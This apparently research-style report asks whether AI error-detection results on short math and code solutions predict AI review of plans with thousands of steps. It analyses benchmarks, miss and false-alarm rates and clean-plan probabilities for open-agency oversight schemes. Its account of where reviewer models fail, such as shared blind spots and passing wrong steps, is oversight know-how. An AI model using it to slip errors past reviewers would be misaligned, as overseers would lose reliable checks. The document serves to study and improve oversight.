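# Do error-detection results on mathematics and code predict the review of plans with thousands of steps?

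## The inference from short chains to long plans

Step-by-step review means checking each part of a piece of work instead of judging it only by its result, as a teacher does when marking every line of a proof or an engineer does when reading a colleague's change to a program before it goes live. AI researchers adopted the practice because language models now write long solutions and plans, in which an early mistake can go unnoticed when pages of sensible-looking work follow it. Researchers have also tested how well AI systems can do the reviewing, mostly on mathematics and code. Most of the solutions in these tests have roughly five to fifty steps, while a plan for a real project can have thousands. Researchers have not yet established whether scores on the short solutions predict how well AI systems review long plans.

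### Plans that someone checks first

Some proposals for safe AI depend on the answer. Eric Drexler proposed an "open agency" in place of a single AI agent that plans and acts on its own. In this design, some models write competing plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and other systems carry out the chosen plan in small increments, within a budget and schedule. Drexler has in mind large tasks, such as building a factory or developing a drug. Because the plan is a document rather than a hidden state inside a neural network, reviewers have a chance to stop a bad one before anyone acts on it.

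The researcher who writes as davidad borrowed the name "open agency" for a more ambitious scheme in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. As *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* explains the scheme, people scrutinise the strategy first, and separate agents with time-bound goals then execute its parts. davidad now regards the original draft as largely outdated by a later programme, Safeguarded AI, but still counts that programme as an open agency architecture. In Drexler's more recent synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, people likewise steer very capable AI through structured workflows.

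A modest version of plan review already exists in robotics. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes planners whose output must pass a check before the robot moves. The check tests whether the conditions each action needs are met beforehand and whether the action leaves things as it should. Where no formal check is available, some designers have a second language model criticise the plan, which gives less assurance.

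According to the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), people cannot realistically audit every step of a hundred-action plan. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), participants who read step-by-step records of an AI agent's work missed small but important errors. Most of these schemes therefore use another AI model for at least part of the review, and people need to know how far to trust that model.

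### A ten-step plan with two mistakes

Suppose an office wants to move its files to a new server. The plan has ten steps:

1. List the folders on the old server.
2. Measure how much space they take.
3. Install the new server.
4. Copy the shared folders across.
5. Set up passwords.
6. Connect the office computers to the new server.
7. Erase the old server.
8. Ask the staff to check that their files are there.
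9. Schedule nightly backups.
10. Write a note for whoever looks after the server next.

Two steps are wrong. Step 4 leaves out the staff's personal folders, and step 7 erases the old server before anyone has looked for missing files.

A *step* here is one unit that a reviewer can judge separately, and the *reviewer* is the person or model that judges it. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong steps that the reviewer passes as correct, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct steps that the reviewer flags as wrong. Suppose a plan has ten steps, two of them wrong, and the reviewer flags one wrong step and one correct step. The miss rate on this plan is one in two, or 50%, and the false alarm rate is one in eight, or 12.5%. Researchers estimate these rates by averaging over hundreds or thousands of cases.

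In many tests, the reviewer must name one particular step, usually the first wrong one, rather than list faults. The share of cases in which the reviewer names that step is the *exact-step accuracy*. This measure is strict. If annotators had marked step 7 as the error, a reviewer who objected that step 8 comes too late would score zero despite understanding the problem.

The office cares more about a third number, the *clean-plan probability*, which is the chance that no error is left after review. This plan is not clean because step 7 is still in place.

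### Three quantities that come apart

People often treat three different probabilities as one when they speak of "error detection": the chance of flagging a given error, the chance of naming exactly the right step, and the chance that no error survives. A simple example shows how they differ. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones, and each judgement is independent of the others. The reviewer reads the plan in order, flags every step that looks wrong, and names the first one. Someone then correctly repairs every flagged step that is actually wrong.

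On the server plan, the reviewer names step 4 only if it raises no false alarm on the three correct steps before it and then flags step 4, which has a probability of 0.98³ × 0.8, or about 75%. The plan has no errors left if the reviewer catches both, which has a probability of 0.8², or 64%. The plan can grow to 100 steps in two ways. The first adds only correct steps, leaving two errors, with the first now at step 40. The second keeps the original density of errors, giving twenty, with the first still at step 4.

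| Plan | A given error is flagged | First wrong step named exactly | No error survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, 2 wrong, first at step 4 | 80% | 75% | 64% |
| 100 steps, 2 wrong, first at step 40 | 80% | 36% | 64% |
| 100 steps, 20 wrong, first at step 4 | 80% | 75% | 1% |

The reviewer judges individual steps equally well in every row. Padding the plan with correct steps halves the exact-step accuracy, because the reviewer has more chances to flag a correct step before reaching the real error, but it leaves the clean-plan probability unchanged. Adding errors in proportion lowers the clean-plan probability and leaves the exact-step accuracy unchanged. This report uses *length curve* to mean a plot of detection against the number of steps or tokens (the word fragments that models read). Anyone who plots one has to state which quantity is on the vertical axis, because exact-step accuracy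 can fall as plans get longer even if the reviewer is no worse at spotting a mistake.

Measurements on real agent runs also show a gap between recognising a failure and locating the first mistake. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, gathered records of AI agents working on software, in a computer terminal and on scientific data, some up to 200 steps long. Annotators marked the first mistake in each failed run, and six frontier models tried to find it. On the terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 recognised 97.8% of the failed runs as failed but named the first mistake exactly in only 32.3%. On the software tasks, its exact-step accuracy was 21.9%, rising to 48.7% when an answer within three steps counted as right.

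Rahman and colleagues conclude that telling whether a run failed is much easier than telling where it failed, and that only locating the failure gets harder with length. The first claim looks weaker when the scores are compared with a simple baseline. Three quarters of the terminal runs in the test had failed, so a judge that called every run a failure would have scored about 86% on F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of accusations that were correct. The best model scored 88%. The published figures also imply that GPT-5.5 flagged about four in five of the correct runs as failures. A high detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. The claim about length rests on the terminal and software runs being about equally long but getting very different detection scores, which shows that something other than length affects detection but doesn't rule out an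 effect of length.

### The gap in length

The best-known tests differ in the reviewer's task as well as in size. In mathematics, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave models 3,400 solutions in which to find the earliest wrong step or judge that every step was right. The task stopped at the first error because later steps are hard to label. If a solution has x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the algebra that follows can be valid and still give a wrong answer, and annotators cannot agree whether to call it correct. *ProcessBench* tested two kinds of reviewer. A *critic model* is a general language model prompted to read the solution and report its errors. A *process reward model* is trained specifically to score each step in turn.

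Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, mostly had GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions. Each solution had an average of 2.1 wrong steps, which is close to the density in the server plan. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, studied the long reasoning that reasoning models produce in mathematics, programming and science. They used their dataset, DeltaBench, to score reviewers on finding every faulty section.

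Two further datasets use records of AI agents that failed at a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asks reviewers of its Who&When dataset to find the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the server plan, correcting either wrong step would have saved the files, so the decisive error is step 4, the earlier of the two. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar task on much longer records and requires that the error still be unrepaired at the end.

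| Dataset | Average length | What counts as one unit |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | 7.1 steps | A paragraph of a solution, re-cut to a standard size |
| PRMBench | 13.4 steps | A line of reasoning in a mathematical solution |
| DeltaBench | 16 sections | A sub-task that groups several steps |
| Who&When | 22.2 steps | One agent's turn |
| LongRCA | 156.3 steps | An event as the original system logged it |
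| Large real-world plans | Thousands of steps | Whatever the planner chose to write as one item |

A plan of 3,000 steps is more than 400 times the length of the average ProcessBench solution and about 19 times that of the average LongRCA record. Formal methods, which prove that a plan meets a specification, are also mostly limited to much shorter plans. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), current verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while autonomous research assistants take 500 or more. One tool handles workflows of 5,000 nodes, but only when the whole workflow is fixed in advance.

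Those ratios are rough because what counts as a step differs from row to row. Models divided their solutions into paragraphs so unevenly that Zheng and colleagues had another model divide them all again. The average DeltaBench solution has 4,418 tokens in its 16 sections, or about 276 tokens a section, and each section may contain several steps as ProcessBench defines them. In one LongRCA record, a single output from a travel-planning agent takes up five numbered steps. Zhang and colleagues warn that the average lengths of such datasets are not directly comparable as measures of difficulty. Steps are even less comparable in plans. "Obtain the building permit" might be one line in a factory plan and stand for months of work, and a planner could turn 300 steps into 3,000 by writing in finer detail without making the project any bigger.

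### The five premises

One inference is that because reviewers do worse as solutions grow from a few steps to a few dozen, they will do much worse on a plan with thousands of steps, perhaps so badly that review is useless. A more hopeful inference is that because reviewers catch many errors in short pieces of work, they can review a long plan by dividing it into short pieces and checking each one. Both inferences from the published scores require some or all of the following premises.

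1. Length causes the measured decline. He and colleagues give a reason to think so: critic models, which read a whole solution at once, scored lower on longer ones, while process reward models, which go section by section, held steadier.

2. The curve keeps its form beyond the data. Rahman and colleagues report the same downward direction for locating mistakes in much longer agent records, and since there is no validated general theory of why long tasks go wrong, as the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes, extending the curve is the natural default.

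3. Misses are independent, so that passing one error makes the reviewer no more likely to pass the next, and a second reviewer is no more likely than usual to pass what the first one passed. Different steps have different content, which makes this plausible, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a task of a million steps that a system completed by splitting up the work, checking for errors locally and taking votes. The premise would fail if *shared misses* were common, meaning errors that several reviewers all pass more often than independence would predict.

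4. A step in a plan is as checkable as a step in mathematics. Drexler's argument points this way, since a plan that other systems are to carry out has to spell out its actions in a form they can interpret, and a small reviewing model that Rahman and colleagues trained on coding and terminal work could also locate mistakes in scientific work it had never seen.

5. Stronger reviewers change the curve in a known way. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote better critiques as they became more capable, so it is tempting to read future reviewers off the trend. The improvement could take the form of a *shift*, in which a reviewer reaches the same reliability at a greater length, or of a *flattening*, in which reliability falls more slowly as length grows. At ten steps the two can look identical, and at 3,000 they can give very different forecasts.

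## How error detection changes with length in mathematics and code

The evidence for the first premise, that length causes the decline, is that reviewers score lower on longer solutions. But researchers have mostly compared short solutions of easy problems with long solutions of hard ones, so difficulty alone could explain the lower scores.

### From school problems to olympiad problems

In ProcessBench, the reviewer either identifies the first wrong step in a solution or declares the solution sound. The problems come from four collections: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (problems up to olympiad level). Zheng and colleagues measured the share of flawed solutions in which each reviewer correctly identified the first wrong step, and the share of sound solutions that it passed. They combined the two into an F1 score, their harmonic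 mean, which stays close to the lower number. A reviewer that approves everything gets 100% on sound solutions and 0% on flawed ones, so its F1 is zero.

In the table, GPT-4o and o1-mini are OpenAI models acting as critics, and Math-Shepherd is a process reward model.

| Problems | Average steps in a flawed solution | GPT-4o (F1) | o1-mini (F1) | Math-Shepherd (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.3 | 79.2 | 93.2 | 47.9 |
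| MATH | 6.8 | 63.6 | 88.9 | 29.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 8.9 | 51.4 | 87.2 | 24.8 |
| Omni-MATH | 8.6 | 53.5 | 82.4 | 23.8 |

Nearly every reviewer in the study did worse on the olympiad problems than on the school problems. The olympiad solutions were also longer, but only by three or four steps. If those extra steps caused all of GPT-4o's drop, and its score kept falling at the same rate, it would reach zero on solutions of about 16 steps.

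PRMBench provides evidence against a steep decline in error detection as solutions get longer. Its 6,216 solutions, drawn from a collection built on the MATH problems, average 13.4 steps. GPT-4o flagged 58% of the wrong steps and accepted 83% of the correct ones. ProcessBench's MATH solutions are about half as long, and GPT-4o identified the first wrong step in 54% of the flawed ones. The comparison can't show that length has no effect, because the tasks differ and GPT-4o itself inserted most of PRMBench's errors.

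Song and colleagues also checked whether an error's position affected how well models detected it. The strongest general models found early and late errors about equally well, and some process reward models did better on late ones. If detection got worse as a model read more steps, late errors should have been the hardest to find.

The best models still scored well below people on PRMBench, with 68.8 against 83.8 on its main score, which combines performance on correct and wrong steps. Some process reward models approved most steps, including wrong ones. ReasonEval-7B, for example, passed 95.5% of correct steps and caught only 21.2% of wrong ones.

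### Long reasoning in DeltaBench

DeltaBench gives the most direct evidence that length affects error detection. Its 1,236 solutions run from 180 to 13,246 tokens, and the longest has 53 sections. Of these solutions, 562 are in mathematics, 373 in programming, 154 in physics, chemistry or biology, and 147 in general reasoning.

Because the reviewer has to find every faulty section, F1 is defined here as it was for the terminal runs, not as in ProcessBench. It is the harmonic mean of *recall*, the share of faulty sections flagged, and *precision*, the share of flags that are right. A reviewer that flagged all ten steps of the server plan would catch both errors, giving it a recall of 100%, but its precision would be only 20% and its F1 33%. He and colleagues calculated F1 separately for each solution and then took the average.

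The best reviewer, GPT-4-turbo, scored 40.8%. On average it missed about 43% of the faulty sections, and more than 60% of its flags were false alarms. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored only 27.0%, and the best process reward model scored 29.2%.

Critic models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o detected errors fairly well in solutions of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, but all the critics did markedly worse between 4,000 and 7,000 tokens. The process reward models' scores changed little with length but were lower overall. He et al. attribute the difference to critics reading the whole solution at once instead of section by section.

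The comparison gives only weak support for that explanation, which, if correct, would make reviewing a long plan in pieces more promising. The six process reward models averaged an F1 of about 14%, so their scores had little room to fall. Besides reading differently from critics, these models produce only a number for each section. He and colleagues counted a section as flagged if its number was more than one standard deviation below the average.

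A fairer comparison would have the same model read both ways. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, did this with eight models reviewing physics solutions. Each model reviewed solutions either whole or one new step at a time, with the later steps hidden. Reviewers did slightly worse step by step, missing 42% of flawed solutions instead of 38% and naming the first wrong step in 20% instead of 26%. Longer solutions also had more chances to be wrongly rejected, because one mistaken flag was enough to reject a solution.

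This shows that going step by step isn't automatically an improvement, but it doesn't rule out reviewing a plan in pieces. Most of the physics solutions were short enough to read comfortably in one go, and someone who divides up a plan can still let the reviewer see the rest of it.

The DeltaBench scores by subject are more reassuring, because they show no sign that critics work only on mathematics. Of the 17 critics, 14 scored lowest on mathematics. GPT-4-turbo had an F1 of 37.6% on mathematics, 43.1% on programming and 45.5% on science. The subjects may, however, differ in difficulty and length.

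The kind of error made a larger difference. Most models were best at recognising calculation errors and worst at recognising strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, had an F1 of 36% on the first and 23% on the second. A plan can have perfect arithmetic and still take a bad approach, so an average over all errors could overstate how well a model detects the ones that matter most.

### What newer reviewers can do

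These scores are all for models from 2024 and early 2025. Researchers still use ProcessBench and PRMBench to test new process reward models, as in *GPRM* (2026), but no ProcessBench scores for 2026 frontier models appear to be public.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a harder successor to ProcessBench, shows what happens when difficulty rises but the number of steps hardly changes. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted 80 recent problems from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematicians then spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. The solutions average about nine steps, much the same as those for ProcessBench's olympiad problems.

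Even so, scores fell sharply for many reviewers. At finding the first error, the open model Llama-3.3-70B scored 58.0 on ProcessBench but 2.5 on Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a leading process reward model, scored 78.3 and 37.3. The weaker reviewers did poorly because they marked nearly every step as correct.

Part of the drop comes from Hard2Verify's stricter standard, which counts a step as wrong if it is insufficiently justified or relies on an earlier mistake. Its steps may also contain more mathematics. But the number of steps can't explain such a large drop. On this evidence, a reviewer can become nearly useless even when solutions don't get longer, because the mathematics is too hard for it.

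GPT-5 did much better, scoring 69.7 on finding the first error and 85.8 on judging every step. When Pandit and colleagues asked it to label each step and took the first one it marked wrong, its score on finding the first error rose to 75.7. The same method raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered the scores of several weaker models. It may have worked better for strong models than the step-by-step reading in the physics study because the reviewer had to judge every step but could still see the whole solution.

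More reasoning also helped. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-120B from low to high, its score on judging steps rose from 61.5 to 74.6. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick reviews barely improved that model's score.

The physics study includes models from 2026. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects. Three frontier models wrote the solutions and made the errors themselves. Without being given the correct answer, Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 73% of the flawed solutions and passed 96% of the sound ones. The averages for all eight reviewers were 62% and 66%.

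### When the reviewer knows the answer

Yeadon and colleagues then told the reviewers the correct final answer, and warned them that a right answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The reviewers missed 17% of flawed solutions, down from 38%. They named the first wrong step in 38% of flawed solutions, up from 26%, but they also flagged a step *after* the first error in 35%, up from 21%. That could be because they were working backwards from the wrong conclusion, although the experiment doesn't prove it.

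Knowing the correct answer helped the reviewers only when the solution's own answer was wrong. In the 24 solutions where the model made a mistake but still reached the right answer, the reviewers caught no more errors with the answer than without it, and possibly fewer.

In a follow-up with seven of the reviewers, Yeadon and colleagues told them that the wrong final answers in a set of solutions were correct. The share of these solutions that the reviewers flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. In more than half of the cases where a reviewer had earlier found the exact error unaided, it now passed the solution.

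Scores may also fall from school problems to olympiad problems because comparing answers becomes less useful. A reviewer that can solve a problem can compare its answer with the solution's to decide whether to look for a mistake. In ProcessBench, 97% of the flawed GSM8K solutions end in a wrong answer, but only 66% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions do. The rest reach the right answer, so comparing answers would not reveal the flaw. The reviewer is also less likely to be able to solve harder problems.

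Plans for real projects rarely come with a known answer to check against. If nobody can tell in advance whether a factory plan will work, scores that partly reflect answer checking will overstate how well the reviewer can find errors in it, even if the plan is short.

### Other things that change with length

Difficulty doesn't always rise with length. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of how models solve problems, found that some of the hardest tasks produced the shortest chains of reasoning. An apparent effect of position also partly reversed when the study compared points with similar numbers of steps remaining, because the groups contained different mixes of tasks. If easy and hard problems are pooled, a plot of error detection against length could therefore rise or fall even if length had no effect.

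Comparing solutions to the same problem helps isolate the effect of length, but the longer solutions are still likely to contain more errors. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 solutions to each problem and found that the longer ones were less often correct. Recognising a flawed solution can therefore become easier with length, even as finding all its errors becomes harder. A reviewer that catches each error with a probability of 60% will notice something wrong in 60% of solutions with one error and, if it catches errors independently, in about 94% of solutions with three.

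Another problem with exact-step accuracy is that guessing raises it less in long solutions. A reviewer that picks one of *n* steps at random has a 1/*n* chance of being right. A reviewer that finds the error in 40% of flawed solutions, whatever their length, and guesses in the rest would therefore score lower on long solutions than on short ones.

| Steps in the solution | Chance that a guess is right | Exact-step accuracy |
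|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 52% |
| 10 | 10% | 46% |
| 50 | 2% | 41% |
| 3,000 | 0.03% | 40% |

The reviewer's score falls by 11 percentage points between 5 and 50 steps, although its skill hasn't changed. Beyond 50 steps, the score barely falls any further. Extending the early part of the curve in a straight line would therefore greatly overestimate the decline at longer lengths.

This effect doesn't explain the decline on ProcessBench. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that a strategy using only the position of steps would be right about 19% of the time on GSM8K and 23% on Omni-MATH, so guessing got no harder. The small model Qwen2.5-7B still dropped from 52% to 33%, which means its advantage over guessing shrank by about two thirds.

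Lenient scoring, which gives credit for picking a step near the error, also rewards lucky guesses because it counts more steps as correct. In *C2-Faith* (2026), reviewers that missed the exact step where researchers had inserted an error often picked one nearby. When Yeadon and colleagues accepted answers within one step of the first error, the reviewers' average score rose by 11 percentage points, but the score expected from random guessing rose by 14. After correcting for chance, the reviewers did no better on the lenient measure than on the strict one.

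Results also depend on where the errors fall. In ProcessBench, a large proportion of first errors come in the first six or so steps, even in the longer solutions. A reviewer can often succeed on a 15-step solution by reading the opening carefully, so the later steps may add little to the test. The position of inserted statements can also affect a model's overall verdict on an answer. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers with their original reasoning, 39.2% when statements were inserted at the end of the reasoning, and 18.4% when they were inserted at the start.

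Longer reasoning also makes it less clear what counts as an error. He and colleagues found that about 27% of the sections in their solutions were redundant, and that roughly two thirds of the models' attempts to reconsider their work were useless. A model might make a false claim while trying an approach that it later abandons. In the physics study's pilot, annotators disagreed about such passages more than about anything else. Experts also find solutions to harder problems more difficult to mark. In ProcessBench, the first three annotators agreed on 67% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but only 48% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions because the annotators couldn't reach agreement. Some of a reviewer's apparent failures on long or difficult work may therefore reflect uncertainty about the right label.

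### Isolating the effect of length

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) comes closest to a controlled test of length. It used artificial proofs of up to 50 steps, built from abstract symbols, and removed a claim on which later steps depended. Each method had to identify the steps that no longer had support. Most methods got sharply worse after only a few steps and ended up with scores of 30% to 40%. One method, ARES, stayed at 89% or above up to 50 steps.

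This is better evidence that length can matter, because the proofs don't get harder the way olympiad problems do. But a longer proof in this test also means a longer chain of consequences to trace from the missing claim. The success of ARES suggests that the decline depends on how a reviewer handles that chain, and isn't an inevitable result of having more steps. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) offers similar evidence from solving problems. It found that most of 16 models could still carry out a simple chain of deductions at 128 steps, although following rules to a conclusion is a different task from finding someone else's mistake.

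A cleaner experiment would take one solution with one known error and cut or pad it to different lengths, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps, without changing the error or the problem. The padding would have to be correct, relevant and about as difficult as the original steps. Researchers would put it before the error in some versions and after it in others, to separate the effect of length from that of position. They would also need an error-free version at each length, because a reviewer could otherwise score well simply by flagging more as the text grew. Reporting the miss rate and the false alarm rate at each length would avoid most of the problem of lucky guesses.

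No one appears to have published this experiment, though researchers have built parts of it. *ReasoningLens* (2026) inserted errors into long reasoning that had first been screened for existing mistakes. The screened reasoning would make good starting material. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number somewhere in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions, leaving the final answer alone. Three reviewers accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones.

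These reviewers barely responded to the altered digit, so testing longer solutions would have produced a flat curve that revealed nothing about the effect of length. A useful test needs errors that reviewers catch reasonably often in short solutions. One altered digit may also be closer to a typing mistake than a reasoning error, especially when the rest of the solution uses the correct value.

Inserted errors may also be easier to notice than natural ones. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted false sums into models' reasoning as the models worked on school problems. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 still reached the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, even though the mistake stayed in their written reasoning. When their reasoning went wrong on its own, the published figures imply that they recovered in at most about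 one case in nine. The study tested models recovering from errors in their own work, but reviewers may also find inserted errors easier to notice. The experiment should therefore include natural errors that experts have located.

Padding shows whether a reviewer can find an error among more text, but the steps of a real plan depend on one another. In the server plan, step 7 is wrong because of step 8, and in a plan of 3,000 steps, two such steps could be a thousand steps apart. A second version of the experiment could keep the number of steps fixed and increase the distance between an error and the information that exposes it. If reviewers got worse with distance but not with the number of steps, a long plan made of nearly separate parts could be easier to review than a short one whose steps all depend on one another.

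## From a miss rate per step to the chance of a clean plan

Even a reviewer who stays equally accurate as plans get longer will leave more errors in a longer plan, because there are more errors to miss. How often a long plan ends up clean, with no errors left, depends partly on the third premise, that misses are independent. If they are, and every plan carries the same risk, a plan of 3,000 steps will almost never be clean. But if the remaining errors are concentrated in a minority of plans, many long plans can be clean even though the average number of errors is the same.

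### When every step carries the same risk

Let *e* be the share of steps that the planner gets wrong and *m* the reviewer's miss rate. As before, assume that someone correctly repairs every wrong step that the reviewer flags. A step then keeps an error only if the planner gets it wrong and the reviewer passes it, which happens with probability *e* × *m*. A plan of *n* steps keeps *n* × *e* × *m* errors on average. If the steps are independent, the chance that the plan has no errors left is (1 − *e* × *m*)ⁿ.

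If 2% of steps contain an error and review misses 30% of errors, each step has a 0.6% chance of still containing an error after review. A 15-step plan then has 0.09 errors left on average, and its chance of being clean is 0.994¹⁵, or about 91%. A 3,000-step plan has 18 errors left on average, and its chance of being clean is 0.994³⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 70 million.

Halving the miss rate to 15% doesn't help much, because it still leaves nine errors on average and about a 1 in 8,000 chance of a clean plan. For a 90% chance of a clean plan, the reviewer could miss only about one error in 570.

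Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, proved a similar result without assuming that steps are independent. They studied a system that checks each step, retries it if the check fails, and builds on the first version that passes. To guarantee a 90% chance that every accepted step is correct, the chance that any one accepted step is wrong must stay below 0.7% for a chain of 15 steps and below about 1 in 28,000 for a chain of 3,000. Extra retries don't lower the chance that an accepted step is wrong, because they only give the system more attempts at passing the same imperfect check. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a system that can repair earlier mistakes may work with a less accurate check.

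These figures give every error equal weight, whether it is a misspelt folder name or an erased server. If only one error in a hundred is serious, and the reviewer misses serious errors as often as others, the 3,000-step plan has about an 84% chance of having no serious errors left after review. That makes review look far more useful, but the reviewer may miss serious errors more often than others, given how poorly most models recognised strategy errors in DeltaBench.

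### When some plans are worse than others

The formula gives every plan the same risk, which is unlikely to be true. A planner that misunderstands the building regulations will get many steps of the same factory plan wrong, and a reviewer with the same misunderstanding will pass them. In the server plan, a reviewer that doesn't know about the staff's personal folders would pass step 4 and any later step that relied on the copy being complete.

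We can represent these differences by giving each plan its own rate of surviving errors per step. Suppose the rates follow a gamma distribution, a standard choice for quantities that can't be negative. The smaller its *shape* parameter, the more the plans differ. If the average rate is *r* and the shape is *s*, the probability that a plan of *n* steps is clean is (1 + *rn*/*s*)⁻ˢ. The table uses an average rate of 0.006, as in the earlier example, and a shape of 0.5.

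| Steps | Errors left on average | Chance of a clean plan, same rate in every plan | Chance of a clean plan, rate varies between plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.09 | 91% | 92% |
| 50 | 0.3 | 74% | 79% |
| 150 | 0.9 | 41% | 60% |
| 500 | 3 | 5% | 38% |
| 3,000 | 18 | 1 in 70 million | 16% |

The two models differ by less than one percentage point at 15 steps, but at 3,000 steps the chance of a clean plan is practically zero under one and about one in six under the other. The shape of 0.5 is only an illustration. With a shape of 2, which means smaller differences between plans, the probability is still 92% at 15 steps but only 1% at 3,000.

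If the miss rate per step varies between plans, the overall chance of a clean plan is higher than if every plan had the average rate, whatever distribution the rates follow. A long plan with the average rate has almost no chance of being clean, so higher rates in some plans remove fewer clean outcomes than lower rates in others add.

Variation in the rate leaves the average at 18 surviving errors per plan but concentrates them in fewer plans. If every 3,000-step plan has the same rate, nearly all keep between 10 and 27 errors. If the rates vary as in the table, half the plans have an expected number below about 8, and the worst tenth contain around 44% of all surviving errors. Someone who carries out many plans would see more of them succeed and a few go very badly.

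The cause of the clustering also affects what we can infer from the reviewer's flags about the errors it missed. If missed errors cluster because the planner does worse on some plans, a plan with many flagged errors probably has many more, and rejecting the whole plan may be wiser than repairing the flagged steps. But if they cluster because the reviewer has blind spots, the worst plans may have few flags, so a short list of flags would be weak evidence that a plan is sound.

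Tests on short plans are a poor way to find out which of the two models in the table is right. Even if researchers knew the average rate exactly, they would need about 13,000 plans of 15 steps to have an 80% chance of telling them apart by the share of clean plans, at the usual 5% significance threshold. ProcessBench has only 3,400 solutions. About 50 plans of 150 steps would be enough, provided that someone had found all the errors in them.

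Short tests would be more informative if they counted the errors left in each plan. About 0.9% of the 15-step plans keep two or more errors if rates vary, compared with 0.4% if they don't. ProcessBench can't supply these counts, because its labels stop at the first error. Datasets that mark every wrong step, such as PRMBench and DeltaBench, can be used to test whether a reviewer that misses one error in a solution is more likely to miss another. If misses were independent, a reviewer with a 30% miss rate would miss both of two errors 9% of the time.

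### The work that false alarms create

A 3,000-step plan with an error rate of 2% has 60 wrong steps and 2,940 correct ones. A reviewer that misses 30% of the errors flags 42 of the wrong steps. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it also flags about 147 correct ones. Someone then has to check 189 flags, and fewer than one in four marks a real error.

That proportion doesn't depend on the plan's length, but the number of flags does. If each flag takes 20 minutes to investigate, a 15-step plan with about one flag needs about 20 minutes of work, while the long plan needs 63 hours.

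False alarms also make it impossible to judge a long plan by whether the reviewer flags any step. With a false alarm rate of 5% per step, a perfect 15-step plan passes without a flag 46% of the time, and a perfect 3,000-step plan practically never does. The rate would have to be about 0.02% for half of the perfect 3,000-step plans to pass.

Published false alarm rates are often above 5%. In PRMBench, GPT-4o flagged 58% of the wrong steps and about 17% of the correct ones. At those rates, it would flag about 35 of the 60 wrong steps in the long plan and about 500 correct ones. Wrong steps make up a much larger share of PRMBench solutions than of the plan, so a much larger share of a similar reviewer's flags would be correct on PRMBench than on the plan.

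A stricter standard for flagging reduces the work but lets more errors through. If it cut the false alarm rate to 0.5% and raised the miss rate to 50%, the reviewer would produce only about 45 flags, two thirds of them right, but would leave 30 errors in the plan instead of 18.

The clean-plan formula also assumes that nobody damages a correct step while responding to a false alarm. If one in ten of the 147 false alarms led to a harmful change, that would add about 15 errors to the 18 that the reviewer missed.

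### The dispute over how AI agents fail

Researchers have had a similar argument about AI agents that carry out tasks. It began with a curve that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses to measure what agents can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They timed skilled people on most of them and ran each AI agent about eight times on every task. They then fitted a curve to each agent's success rate as a function of the logarithm of the time a person needs.

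An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The dispute is about why the curve falls as tasks get longer, rather than how fast horizons have grown, which is the result Kwa and colleagues are best known for.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a task's length is the time a person would take to do it. This is the independent case with minutes in place of steps. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

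Ord tested the idea by comparing the lengths of task that an agent can complete 80% and 50% of the time. If the idea is right, the first should be about a third of the second. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data.

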